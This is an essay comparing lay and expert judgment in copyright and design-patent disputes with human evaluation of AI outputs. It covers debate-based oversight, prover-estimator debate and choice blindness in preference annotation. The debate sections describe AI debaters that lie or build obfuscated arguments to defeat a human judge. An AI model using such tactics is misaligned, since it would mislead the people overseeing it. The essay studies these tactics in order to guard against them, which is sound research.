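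These weights are invented, and the example gives every judge the same weakness. Suppose instead that 30% of judges check the arithmetic and choose correctly 95% of the time, while the rest behave as before. The average chance of a correct choice rises to 55%, and a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 84% of the time. With these numbers, the majority is more likely to be right than wrong once slightly more than a fifth of the judges check. The skeptics' conclusion about crowds therefore depends on very few people being able and willing to check. That is plausible for a long legal argument but much less so for the price of a jacket.

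## The case for helping the non-expert compare

A crowd goes wrong when too few of its members can check what they are judging. Experts could replace them, or lay judges could keep the decision and get help with checking, such as an older design, a written critique or an opponent's argument shown beside the two items. This help should raise $w_q$, the weight a judge gives to the target property in the weighted score, and it need not reduce the judge's preference for polish.

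### A third nail buffer

US design patent law provides an example. In *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, had to compare two nail buffers. Egyptian Goddess had patented a hollow, square tube with raised buffing pads on three of its four sides. Swisa sold a hollow, square tube with pads on all four. Side by side, they look like the same product with one pad added. Egyptian Goddess's expert, Kathleen Eaton, did not believe the extra pad would greatly change the overall look for an ordinary buyer.

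The court then brought in the prior art, meaning earlier designs against which it could compare both buffers.

| Nail buffer | Shape | Core | Pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falley (earlier) | Four-sided | Solid | All four sides |
| Nailco (earlier) | Triangular | Hollow | All three sides |
| Egyptian Goddess (patented) | Square | Hollow | Three of four sides |
| Swisa (accused) | Square | Hollow | All four sides |

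Swisa's buffer differs from each of the other three by only one of these features, so its likeness to the patented buffer doesn't set that buffer apart. Nailco's buffer already had the hollow body and raised pads that made Swisa's buffer and the patented one look alike. The patented design added a fourth side with no pad, but every side of Swisa's buffer has a pad. The court remarked that Eaton could as easily have said that Nailco's buffer resembled Swisa's. Swisa's expert said that buyers can tell a "three-way" buffer from a "four-way" one at a glance. The court ruled that no reasonable jury could find infringement.

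The missing pad had seemed a detail until adding two more buffers to the original two made it the main difference. The court explained that it can be hard to say "whether one thing is like another without being given a frame of reference." It cited a 1902 case about the shape of a bell, in which the frame of reference was a door knob. The defendant won because its bell differed from the patented bell more than the patented bell differed from the knob.

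The court also dropped a separate "point of novelty" test, under which the patent owner had to show that the defendant had taken whatever was new in the design. When a design had several new features, the result could depend on which one a court picked. The ordinary observer now judges the whole appearance, taking earlier designs into account.

A defendant who wants to rely on earlier designs has to produce them, because the defendant has the motive to find the most telling ones. An interested party therefore does the searching, but the observer still makes the judgment. That party may choose a misleading example, so the other side needs a chance to respond.

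The case provides little evidence about lay people. Judges decided it without a trial, by imagining a buyer who knew the earlier buffers. A real shopper who had never seen Nailco's buffer might still have mistaken Swisa's for the patented one, which was the injury that worried the Supreme Court in *Gorham*.

### Looking for similarities or differences

The Federal Circuit has since divided over a dispute about hand-held massagers, *Range of Motion Products, LLC v. Armaid Company Inc* (2026). The trial judge in Maine found that Range of Motion's patented design and a rival product, the Armaid2, looked "quite similar" at a conceptual level. But much of the likeness, including the clamshell shape of the arms, was functional, and a design patent protects only ornamental features. The judge listed differences, such as larger slots and a blunter hinge, called the designs "plainly dissimilar" and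 ended the case without a jury. Two of the three appeals judges agreed.

Chief Judge Moore dissented, arguing that a sentence in *Egyptian Goddess* had accidentally changed the question courts ask. That sentence allowed courts to skip the prior art when two designs were clearly distinct, and judges had begun asking whether designs were dissimilar instead of whether they were substantially the same. Moore compared this to a children's spot-the-difference puzzle, in which searching for small differences makes people overlook how alike the pictures are.

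Moore cited a survey in which people looked at designs from cases where higher courts had upheld findings of infringement. When asked whether the designs were plainly dissimilar, over 60% said yes. The dissent gives no figure for people asked whether the same designs were substantially similar, so the result could reflect the question's wording or disagreement with the courts.

The majority replied that the trial judge had weighed similarities as well as differences, and that Moore's comparison of two pictures left out function. That is a fair point about which features should count, but it doesn't answer the worry that a question's wording steers the person answering it. The same worry applies when annotators compare AI answers, since "Which is better?" and "Which contains a mistake?" may lead them to look for different things.

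Adding a third massager to the comparison didn't settle the matter either. The majority thought that a comparison with Armaid's older model, the Armaid1, supported its conclusion. Moore looked at the same three pictures and thought the older model's large base and differently shaped arms made the two newer massagers look more alike. Nailco's buffer had been more useful, probably because it had a pad on every side, like Swisa's, and that was the feature in dispute.

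In August 2026, the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case, with four of the eleven participating judges dissenting. The American Intellectual Property Law Association had urged the court to abandon any separate "plainly dissimilar" threshold (AIPLA, 2026). Range of Motion has until December 21 to seek Supreme Court review (EconoTimes, *Range of Motion Gets 42-Day Extension in Design Patent Case*, 2026).

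### A written critique of each answer

When people compare AI answers, the helpful third item could be a critique. A critique of the polished answer to the jacket question might read, "Take 20% off $96 and you get $76.80, not $80." Someone who would never have thought of this check can still do it with a phone calculator.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests using critiques for tasks that are harder to judge than a robot's backflip. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice alone, and a system trained to point out flaws could help.

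But a critique can be wrong too. Someone could object to the correct answer by writing, "20% of $80 is $16, so the price can't have been as high as $100." This repeats the original mistake, and a judge who fell for it once may fall for it again, so the other side should be allowed to reply.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system, the coder, writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding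 the rest of the code.

### Why one false step can be enough

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The debates are used to train the systems, and a user could later get the answer without a debate.

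The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and has time to test one number, but not all sixteen.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second half contains only two, so he challenges it.
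2. Alice divides her three, claiming one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim.
3. Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair.
4. Alice has to name the prime, and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

Alice can move the error but can't remove it, because the parts must add up to her total. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds of halving, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had said six and defended it correctly, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

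The judge never sees most of the argument, but has reason to believe it because an able opponent who wanted to win attacked its weakest point and failed. Similarly, a novice can count the score to tell which of two Go masters won, without understanding the moves.

Computer science has a precise version of this idea. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that looks at a question $q$, a statement $x$ from Alice and a reply $y$ from Bob, and returns 1 if Alice wins. Alice has a winning statement if

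$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

or, in words, if she can say something that survives every possible reply. Without Bob, the algorithm can only confirm answers that come with a proof it can check by itself, the class of problems known as NP. With enough rounds of debate, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes perfect play by advocates with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and the only experiment they report used software as the judge.

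A human judge could fail in ways that $H$ can't. Debate needs a rule that one refuted point loses the argument, even if that side made other points. If Bob makes a moving point and a misleading one, and Alice exposes only the second, the judge may still side with Bob. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, but this won't help if the judges share the belief. Some conclusions also rest on many pieces of weak evidence, with no single false step. For these, the proposal is to make advocates state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.

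### Arguments too tangled to refute

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half was wrong. But a dishonest advocate can break an easy question into pieces so hard that the opponent knows one must be false but can't tell which. The researcher Beth Barnes described this in 2020 and named it the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

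The example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten, and then does the same with his next pick, he has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing right all three times.

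One reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), does without this kind of subdivision. It describes debates that an honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But the advocates have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For the software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

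Prover-estimator debate keeps the subdivision but no longer requires Bob to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, separately and together. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to the size of his error. In most rounds, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's new estimates with his last one. At the end, a person judges a single simple claim.

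In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor and that he has no idea which. Each of Alice's claims then has a 90% chance of being true, but they can't all be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without it. Bob's estimate for that range was off by only ten percentage points, so she earns little, and Bob has rejected her conclusion without finding the flaw.

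The price is that Bob can use the same tactic against the truth. Suppose the number really is prime and all ten claims are correct. A dishonest Bob could still insist that one of them is false, and each estimate would again be off by only ten points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory to an honest prover only if the argument is stable. Stability limits how far small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, for any $\epsilon$,

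$$\Pr(\text{claim } i \text{ is wrong}) \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

For ten claims that must all be true, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can be enough to overturn the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, $\rho$ is 4, because a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn it. Fragile arguments require more training, because it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates of $d$ rounds to get a useful signal. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug and 1,000 for the ten claims. The method looks better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a proof-checking program.

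The paper proves that some estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, even when the argument is unstable, without using much more compute than the prover. But the proof builds this estimator with a procedure that needs the right answers in advance, so it doesn't give developers a practical way to make one. They would have to hope that training finds one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier statement of the main theorem.

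The theory also assumes that the person judges the last round correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems. If most people misjudge a certain kind of simple claim in the same way, a debater who learns this has a reason to steer the argument toward claims of that kind.

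## Do jurors compare the works or the way they are presented?

Researchers can test whether lay judges share an error even when nobody knows the right answer. They show two groups the same pair of works, change something for one group that should make no difference, and see whether the groups disagree. If they do, something other than the works influenced at least one group. Jamie Lund, a law professor, did this with songs, and Balganesh and colleagues did it with pictures. Other studies compare lay judgments with court decisions, so their results are only as reliable as those decisions.

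### The same songs, performed two ways

A recorded song usually has two US copyrights, often with different owners. One covers the composition, including its melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics. The other covers the recording, including the performers' choices of tempo, key, instruments and style. If a dispute is about the composition, everything about the performance is a surface feature. But most jurors can't read sheet music, so they know the composition only through a performance, according to a review of Lund's work in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors review recent scholarship.

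Lund's 2011 experiment used two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. One pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and the earlier "One of Those Love Songs." According to Lund's project page, the *Music Copyright Project*, some randomly chosen participants heard the songs performed with the same timbre, orchestration, tempo, key and style. The others heard the same two compositions with those features different. Participants rated the similarity from 1 to 5 and decided, using a standard jury instruction, whether the songs were substantially similar.

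When the performances were alike, 86% of participants said the songs were substantially similar. When the performances differed, 85% said they were not. Jotwell's review doesn't give group sizes, but a gap that wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with 20 people in each group. Whichever answer was legally correct, at least 85% of one group was wrong, and if the groups were the same size, participants as a whole were right about half the time.

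The logistic curve that describes preferences also gives a measure of this effect. On that curve, a chance of 86% corresponds to a score of about +1.8 and a chance of 15% to about −1.7, so changing the performances moved the score by about 3.5. The midpoint of the two scores is almost zero, which corresponds to an even chance. This suggests that listeners were undecided between the compositions and chose based on the performances.

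The other pair was "Feelings" and "Pour Toi," which a jury had found similar in the original lawsuit. Participants were again more likely to find similarity when the performances matched, but the gap was smaller. Lund's explanation is that performance matters less when the compositions are nearly identical. But the gap could shrink even if performance influenced listeners just as much. If the near-identical melodies added 3 to the score and the performances still moved it up or down by 1.8, 99% of people would find similarity with matching performances and 77% with different ones. Jotwell also mentions that the order in which people heard the pairs may have affected their answers.

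Lund tested only two pairs of songs, and changed so many features at once that the experiment can't show which mattered most. For the Carey pair, though, the answer depended almost entirely on how the songs were presented, which jurors must legally ignore.

### What people know about the creator

Jurors also hear how each work came about. They usually judge similarity only after finding that the defendant copied. Balganesh and colleagues suspected that knowing about the copying would make the works look more alike.

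In the first experiment, 152 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. Some read that the creator of the right-hand image had copied from the left-hand one, and others read that the creator hadn't known about it. All were told to compare only the works. People who read about copying gave an average rating of 4.61, and the rest gave 4.28.

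Two pairs of rugs account for nearly half of that difference, and they were the only pairs that showed a significant effect individually. Without them, the overall effect falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .068). But ratings rose for seven of the eight pairs and barely changed for the other, so the effect looks small but fairly general.

The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a scale from 1 to 10. All 352 participants knew that one photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. Some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others that it had taken about ten minutes. The average rating was 7.2 in the two-month group and 6.7 in the ten-minute group, and the share of ratings at 5 or below was 17% and 26%, respectively. Jurors should give the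 photographer's effort no weight, because the Supreme Court rejected hard work as a basis for copyright in the 1991 telephone directory case.

Another 141 people read either that sales of the original had fallen by more than 60% since the copy appeared or that sales hadn't changed. The sales information didn't affect the ratings, though effort had. This fits poorly with the reasoning in *Arnstein*, where Judge Frank wanted lay listeners to decide because a songwriter's income depends on them.

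This evidence is weaker than Lund's. After seeing their first results, Balganesh and colleagues dropped the sales question, which showed no effect, and added participants to the labor comparison. Extending a comparison after looking at the data can raise the chance of a false positive, and the labor result wasn't strong (p = .030). The sales result comes from about 70 people per group, too few to rule out a small effect.

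Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher ratings. People who know that one image is a copy may search for similarities and notice fewer of the differences, or they may disapprove of the copying and want the copier punished. Disapproval explains the labor result better, because everyone in that experiment already knew about the copying.

If everyone who gave a rating above 5 had voted for infringement, the two-month story would have added eight or nine votes per hundred. This is a shift of about 0.5 on the logistic scale, roughly a seventh of the shift in Lund's Carey pair, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. The effect might be larger at a trial, where jurors hear from an aggrieved artist instead of reading one neutral sentence. But other considerations can outweigh it. The *Sedlik* jurors knew about the tracing and still found no substantial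 similarity.

### The wording of the question

Before the massager case, the Federal Circuit had agreed to end a dispute over fiberglass swimming pools without a trial because the two designs were "plainly dissimilar" (*North Star Technology International Ltd. v. Latham Pool Products, Inc*, 2025). The pools had similar geometric shapes and angular edges, but these were common in earlier pools, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Circuit Sinks Appeal Over Design Patent Claiming Well-Known Pool Features*.

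When North Star asked for a rehearing, the Institute for Design Science and Public Policy (2025), a nonprofit that promotes design rights, sent the court a survey by the consulting firm Mauro Usability Science. It is probably the survey that Chief Judge Moore later cited in the massager case. The firm showed consumers pairs of designs from two disputes in which courts had found infringement, and asked whether each pair was plainly dissimilar. White had patented two spoon and fork designs; 72% said one was plainly dissimilar to Gorham's, and 74% said so of the other. For Apple's and Samsung's designs, the figure was 62%.

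The firm concluded that the words "plainly dissimilar" change the outcome. But its memo, like Moore's dissent, reports no answers to whether the designs were "substantially the same," so the respondents may simply have disagreed with the courts. The memo also includes no pairs that courts had found non-infringing, so the respondents might have called almost any two designs plainly dissimilar.

Respondents could reasonably have disagreed with the Supreme Court about the spoons. They had two designs in front of them and were asked how the designs differed, so they were closer to the trial court's careful examiner than to the Supreme Court's ordinary shopper.

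There are other reasons for caution. The memo is a draft. About 900 people took part in the firm's wider study, but not all of them answered these questions, and the memo doesn't report how many did. The firm applies its findings to judges without having surveyed any. It also developed a survey method that companies use in design lawsuits, which gives it an interest in persuading courts to rely on consumers.

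*Pool Design Patent Owner Loses Bid For Fed. Circ. Rehearing* (Kass, 2025) reported the court's refusal to reconsider in September 2025. The court also declined to rehear the massager case, again choosing not to revisit the "plainly dissimilar" language, as Banner Witcoff's *Federal Circuit Denies En Banc Review in Design Case* (2026) explains.

### Side by side or from memory

Shoppers often see one product and only remember the other. Trademark lawyers measure confusion between brands with two standard kinds of survey, each named after a court case. In an Eveready survey, people see only the defendant's product and say who they think makes it. In a Squirt survey, they see or hear both brands and say whether they think the same company is behind them. The Eveready format is closer to shopping from memory, but it works best when the older brand is well known. The Squirt format also works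 for lesser-known brands, but presenting both brands prompts people to compare them and suggests a possible connection. It suits products that shoppers come across together.

A side-by-side comparison can therefore push people toward seeing either differences or similarities. It makes differences easier to see, as Renwick found with White's spoons. But people also infer from it that someone thinks the two things are related, and they take a cue from the question about what to look for. Balganesh and colleagues asked how similar the images were, which they suspect led people to search for similarities, while Mauro asked about dissimilarity. Neither experiment tested the same question both side by side and from memory, so they don't show how much the viewing format matters.

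Nobody can properly listen to two songs at once, so comparing music always depends partly on memory. It also depends on which passages people hear. In a lawsuit, the copyright owner picks out the passages that sound alike and tells jurors what to notice. Lee and Moshirnia, in *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, question whether jurors prompted this way still represent an ordinary audience. They designed an experiment to test their prediction that lay people find substantial similarity more often when told what the alleged similarities are, but their abstract gives no result. The answer would also matter for AI oversight, because a written critique directs an annotator's attention to whatever its author chose to mention.

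### Lay listeners compared with courts

*Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) tested how often lay listeners agree with courts. Twenty people judged 17 American and Japanese cases from full recordings, melodies alone or lyrics alone. Participants matched the courts in 50–60% of cases under all three conditions. The researchers had expected melodies to produce the most agreement, because courts have traditionally treated melody as the key to infringement.

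In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with more cases, from seven jurisdictions and dated 1915 to 2018. The outcome was infringement in 18 and no infringement in 22. One group of 28 people heard the recordings, and another 23 people judged the melodies and the lyrics. Most had little musical experience, and almost all were native Chinese speakers, although 30 of the cases were American. The excerpts averaged 25 seconds and covered the passages in dispute. For the melody versions, a digital piano played both tunes in the same key and at the same tempo. After reading the jury instruction from Lund's experiment, participants rated the similarity from 1 to 5 and said whether the defendant's song infringed.

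The team also scored each pair with software that moves two melodies into the same key, ignores their rhythm, lines up the notes and counts the matches. If the melodies have $L_1$ and $L_2$ notes and $M$ of them match, the score is

$$\text{percent melodic identity} = 100 \times \frac{M}{(L_1 + L_2)/2}$$

Melodies of 10 and 12 notes with 6 matches score about 55%. The software predicts infringement when the score is above a chosen cutoff.

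| Method | Share of case outcomes matched |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no infringement" | 55% |
| Average listener, lyrics only | 51.5% |
| Average listener, melody only | 57.5% |
| Average listener, full recording | 57.9% |
| Melody software, cutoffs from earlier studies | 68–70% |
| Melody software, cutoff fitted to these cases | 75% |
| Listeners' pooled ratings of full recordings | 83% |

The average listener did barely better than someone who always answered "no infringement." Listeners tended to give that answer and were more accurate when it was correct.

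The 83%, or 33 of the 40 cases, is a different kind of figure, which Yuan and colleagues call the "maximal accuracy." They appear to have calculated it in the same way as the software's 75%, by averaging the listeners' ratings for each case and then choosing the cutoff that best separated the infringing cases from the others. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, and choosing a cutoff corrects for the listeners' shared reluctance to find infringement. But choosing the cutoff on the same 40 cases inflates the result. The software's score fell from 30 cases to 27 or 28 when the team used cutoffs from earlier studies. A similar drop would leave the listeners with 30 or 31, still well above the 22 that someone would get by always answering "no infringement."

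The listeners could therefore rank cases by similarity as a group much better than they could answer yes or no individually. That supports the idea that people are better at relative judgments than absolute ones. But to correct the yes-or-no answers, the researchers needed a set of cases whose outcomes they already knew, because they could not otherwise tell how far to move the cutoff.

Pooling listeners' judgments also has limits, because accuracy varied much more between cases than between listeners. On some cases, most listeners disagreed with the outcome, and a larger group would probably have disagreed too.

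### A cue that works until someone changes it

Performance misled Lund's participants, but Yuan and colleagues' participants did no worse with full recordings than with melodies alone. Their pooled ratings predicted the outcomes best when based on full recordings, but in a statistical model that combined the measures, those ratings did only slightly better than the melody software.

When Yuan and colleagues' participants heard only the melodies, their ratings closely followed the software's score for matching notes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.41 when they heard full recordings. Squaring these figures shows that matching notes can account for about 59% of the variation in ratings for melodies and 17% for recordings. People who heard the full recordings were relying much more on something other than the notes.

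Both results make sense if performance is usually a useful clue. A songwriter who borrows a tune may well borrow its tempo and feel too, whereas unrelated songs often differ in both. Someone who has heard only ordinary records could reasonably conclude that songs that sound alike are more likely to share a composition. Lund made this clue useless by changing the performances while keeping the compositions the same. Polish in an AI answer is likewise a useful clue to quality only while the two tend to go together.

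A songwriter who sues over copying would like jurors to hear the two songs performed alike, and the defendant would like them performed differently. In the case over the 2013 hit "Blurred Lines," a central issue was whether jurors should hear the full recording of the older song or only a rendition of the sheet music on file at the US Copyright Office.

A new arrangement can also hide a copied melody, even when nobody intends it to. A judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord." More than half of the notes match, but Yuan and colleagues' listeners gave the recordings an average similarity rating below 2 out of 5. The different arrangements may explain the low rating, though the study didn't test this.

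Playing both songs in the same arrangement wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a shared arrangement makes the songs sound more alike, and jurors are judging how alike they are. Lund's 86% may be too high for this reason, just as the 15% may be too low because the performances differed. This problem doesn't arise when someone chooses the better of two AI answers, since giving both the same polish favors neither.

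A court could check whether a shared arrangement makes songs seem copied by playing jurors unrelated songs in the same arrangement. In a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, listeners almost always recognized that randomly matched songs were not copies. A shared piano sound evidently doesn't make unrelated tunes seem copied, so the risk is mainly in borderline cases.

Lund discussed letting jurors hear several recordings of each piece, as well as using expert evidence and special verdict forms. According to Jotwell, Lund warned that these measures might have little effect because jurors are likely to have a poor grasp of what counts as original.

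### Court decisions as a standard of truth

Ratings of full recordings may have matched the outcomes so well partly because listeners and jurors made the same mistake. Courts usually let jurors hear recordings too, and if the performances swayed them, listeners who were swayed in the same way would match their verdicts. So we can't tell from agreement with courts alone whether listeners were accurate or shared the courts' bias.

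Court decisions also depend on facts that listeners can't hear in the music. In two of the 40 cases, *Selle v. Gibb* and *Repp v. Webber*, the melodies were remarkably similar, but the defendants won by showing that they were unlikely to have known the other song. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, the two drum patterns were nearly identical, but a judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was common enough for someone to have created it independently. A listener who inferred infringement from the similarity in these cases would have been counted as wrong, even though the similarity was real.

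Some of the court decisions may be mistaken. In the "Blurred Lines" case, the courts held Pharrell Williams and Robin Thicke liable for infringing Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" and awarded more than $5 million. One of the three appeals judges dissented, arguing that the Gaye family's expert had "cherry-picked brief snippets." Yuan and colleagues found that 45% of the notes matched in the phrase the expert emphasized, not significantly more than expected by chance. They also point out that the courts overturned a jury's verdict against Katy Perry in a later case that rested on a similar combination of common elements. Their accuracy figures still count anyone who found no infringement in "Blurred Lines" as wrong.

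Disputes that reach a decision are also unusual, because lawsuits are expensive and people tend to settle or drop the clearest ones. One of the 40 cases, from Japan, is an exception because the two melodies were identical. The publisher apologized and fired the songwriter, and the study counts the case as infringement even though the parties settled without a court ruling. Most of the other cases were less obvious, so lay listeners would probably do better on a more ordinary mix of songs.

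Yuan and colleagues suggest building future tests from cover versions or from songs altered by known amounts. Researchers would then know how much of a composition two recordings share and could vary the performance separately, as Lund did. Such a test would measure whether people can hear a shared composition, which is a narrower question than whether someone copied too much of it.

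## Do non-experts prefer the better AI answer, and do experts do better?

Researchers can study lay judgment of AI outputs without using court decisions as the standard. They can show the same pairs to lay people and experts, hide who or what wrote them, and see where the two groups choose differently. Someone still has to decide which group chose better, which is much harder when the outputs are stories than when they are answers about the price of a jacket.

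### The same fiction, judged by writers and by the public

Early studies of AI writing seemed to contradict one another. Porter and Machery (2024) found that lay readers often preferred AI-generated poems to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. In other studies, literary experts ranked professional writers above AI. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares these results and suggests that lay and expert readers value different features of a text. But the studies also used different texts, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

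Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had experts and non-experts judge the same pairs of human and AI excerpts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from US master's programs in creative writing, and the non-experts were 516 college-educated readers recruited online. The experts also wrote the human excerpts, imitating passages by 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions and sample passages. In some comparisons the judges chose the better-written excerpt, and in others the one closer to the author's style. No expert judged a pair that included their own writing. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and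 ran the comparisons again.

| Comparison with a human writer | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper's own figures look more dramatic because most of them are odds ratios. For the quality of prompted AI writing, the experts' ratio is 0.13, which the paper treats as a nearly eight-fold preference for human writing. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a pair, those odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. Its square root is 0.36, which corresponds to a 27% chance of choosing AI. The same calculation converts the experts' ratio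 of 1.87 for fine-tuned writing to 58%, which matches the probability the paper gives.

Experts and non-experts were 30 percentage points apart in how often they preferred the prompted AI's writing for quality, with one group above 50% and the other below. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing more often, and the gap narrowed to 12 points.

Experts also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, experts scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted excerpts, and general readers scored 0.08. General readers slightly preferred AI overall, but their tastes varied so much that knowing one reader's choice would barely help predict another's.

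The experts seem to have been reacting partly to recognizable habits of AI prose. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as AI-written, and experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more confidently Pangram flagged it. General readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the experts' aversion, so most of it remains unexplained. Pangram flagged only 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, and the experts' aversion to these largely disappeared. Experts' ability to recognize AI prose is therefore useful only while models keep the habits that experts have learned to spot.

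These experts were not neutral, though. They came from the same small group that had written the human excerpts, and people who train in similar programs may share tastes that have little to do with quality. Publishers might reasonably care more about general readers, who buy most of the books. By the reasoning in *Gorham*, the target property would then be how much the public likes the writing, and experts would be the wrong people to ask. A creative writing teacher using AI feedback on students' work would need the experts' standard instead.

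### What readers say they noticed

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges to explain such choices in two to five sentences, quoting from the excerpts. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often called one excerpt easier to follow. They also mentioned emotional impact but didn't analyze how the writing achieved it. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure.

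The lay judges' emphasis on ease fits *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, in which participants read pairs of human and AI texts. They found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was human, which led them to wrong answers. Participants who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption. This is encouraging for annotator training because it suggests that lay people can adjust how much they rely on a clue once they learn that it is misleading.

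Readability can be part of quality, as in a wedding toast. But a more readable sentence may make a difficult novel worse, and a medical answer may be easier to read because it leaves out a complication.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the experts after telling them that they had sometimes preferred AI writing. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI prose from human prose, and some began to question their criteria. Others moved away from judging the prose alone and put more value on the writer's intentions and process. The excerpts were the same, but the experts now knew more about their origin. Hiding the origin is right for a test of prose quality, but it prevents a blind comparison from measuring everything that readers value in a book.

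### Explaining a choice they did not make

The reasons people write down may not be the reasons for their choices. In the original "choice blindness" experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly gave some of them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

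In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the same method to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset for RLHF research. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked the participant to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading saying the participant had selected it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

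One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The chosen response connected the name with Venus, which shines brightly before dawn. The swapped response said Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have assumed that the website had made an error, or that paid participants weren't supposed to complain. Other participants justified a swapped response with details that appeared only in their real choice, so they evidently remembered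 some of it.

The page also made the swap hard to catch. It showed one response by itself, without its original letter (A or B), so participants had to rely on memory. The responses were up to 500 characters long, and many pairs were probably close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, whereas researchers and annotators agreed on 63% when Anthropic built the dataset.

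Wu concludes that annotators construct their preferences during the task instead of reporting stable ones. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because participants made each choice with both responses in front of them, before any swap. They could have chosen carefully and then forgotten the details within a minute. To find out whether the choices were stable, an experimenter would have to show people the same pairs again a week later and count how often they changed their minds.

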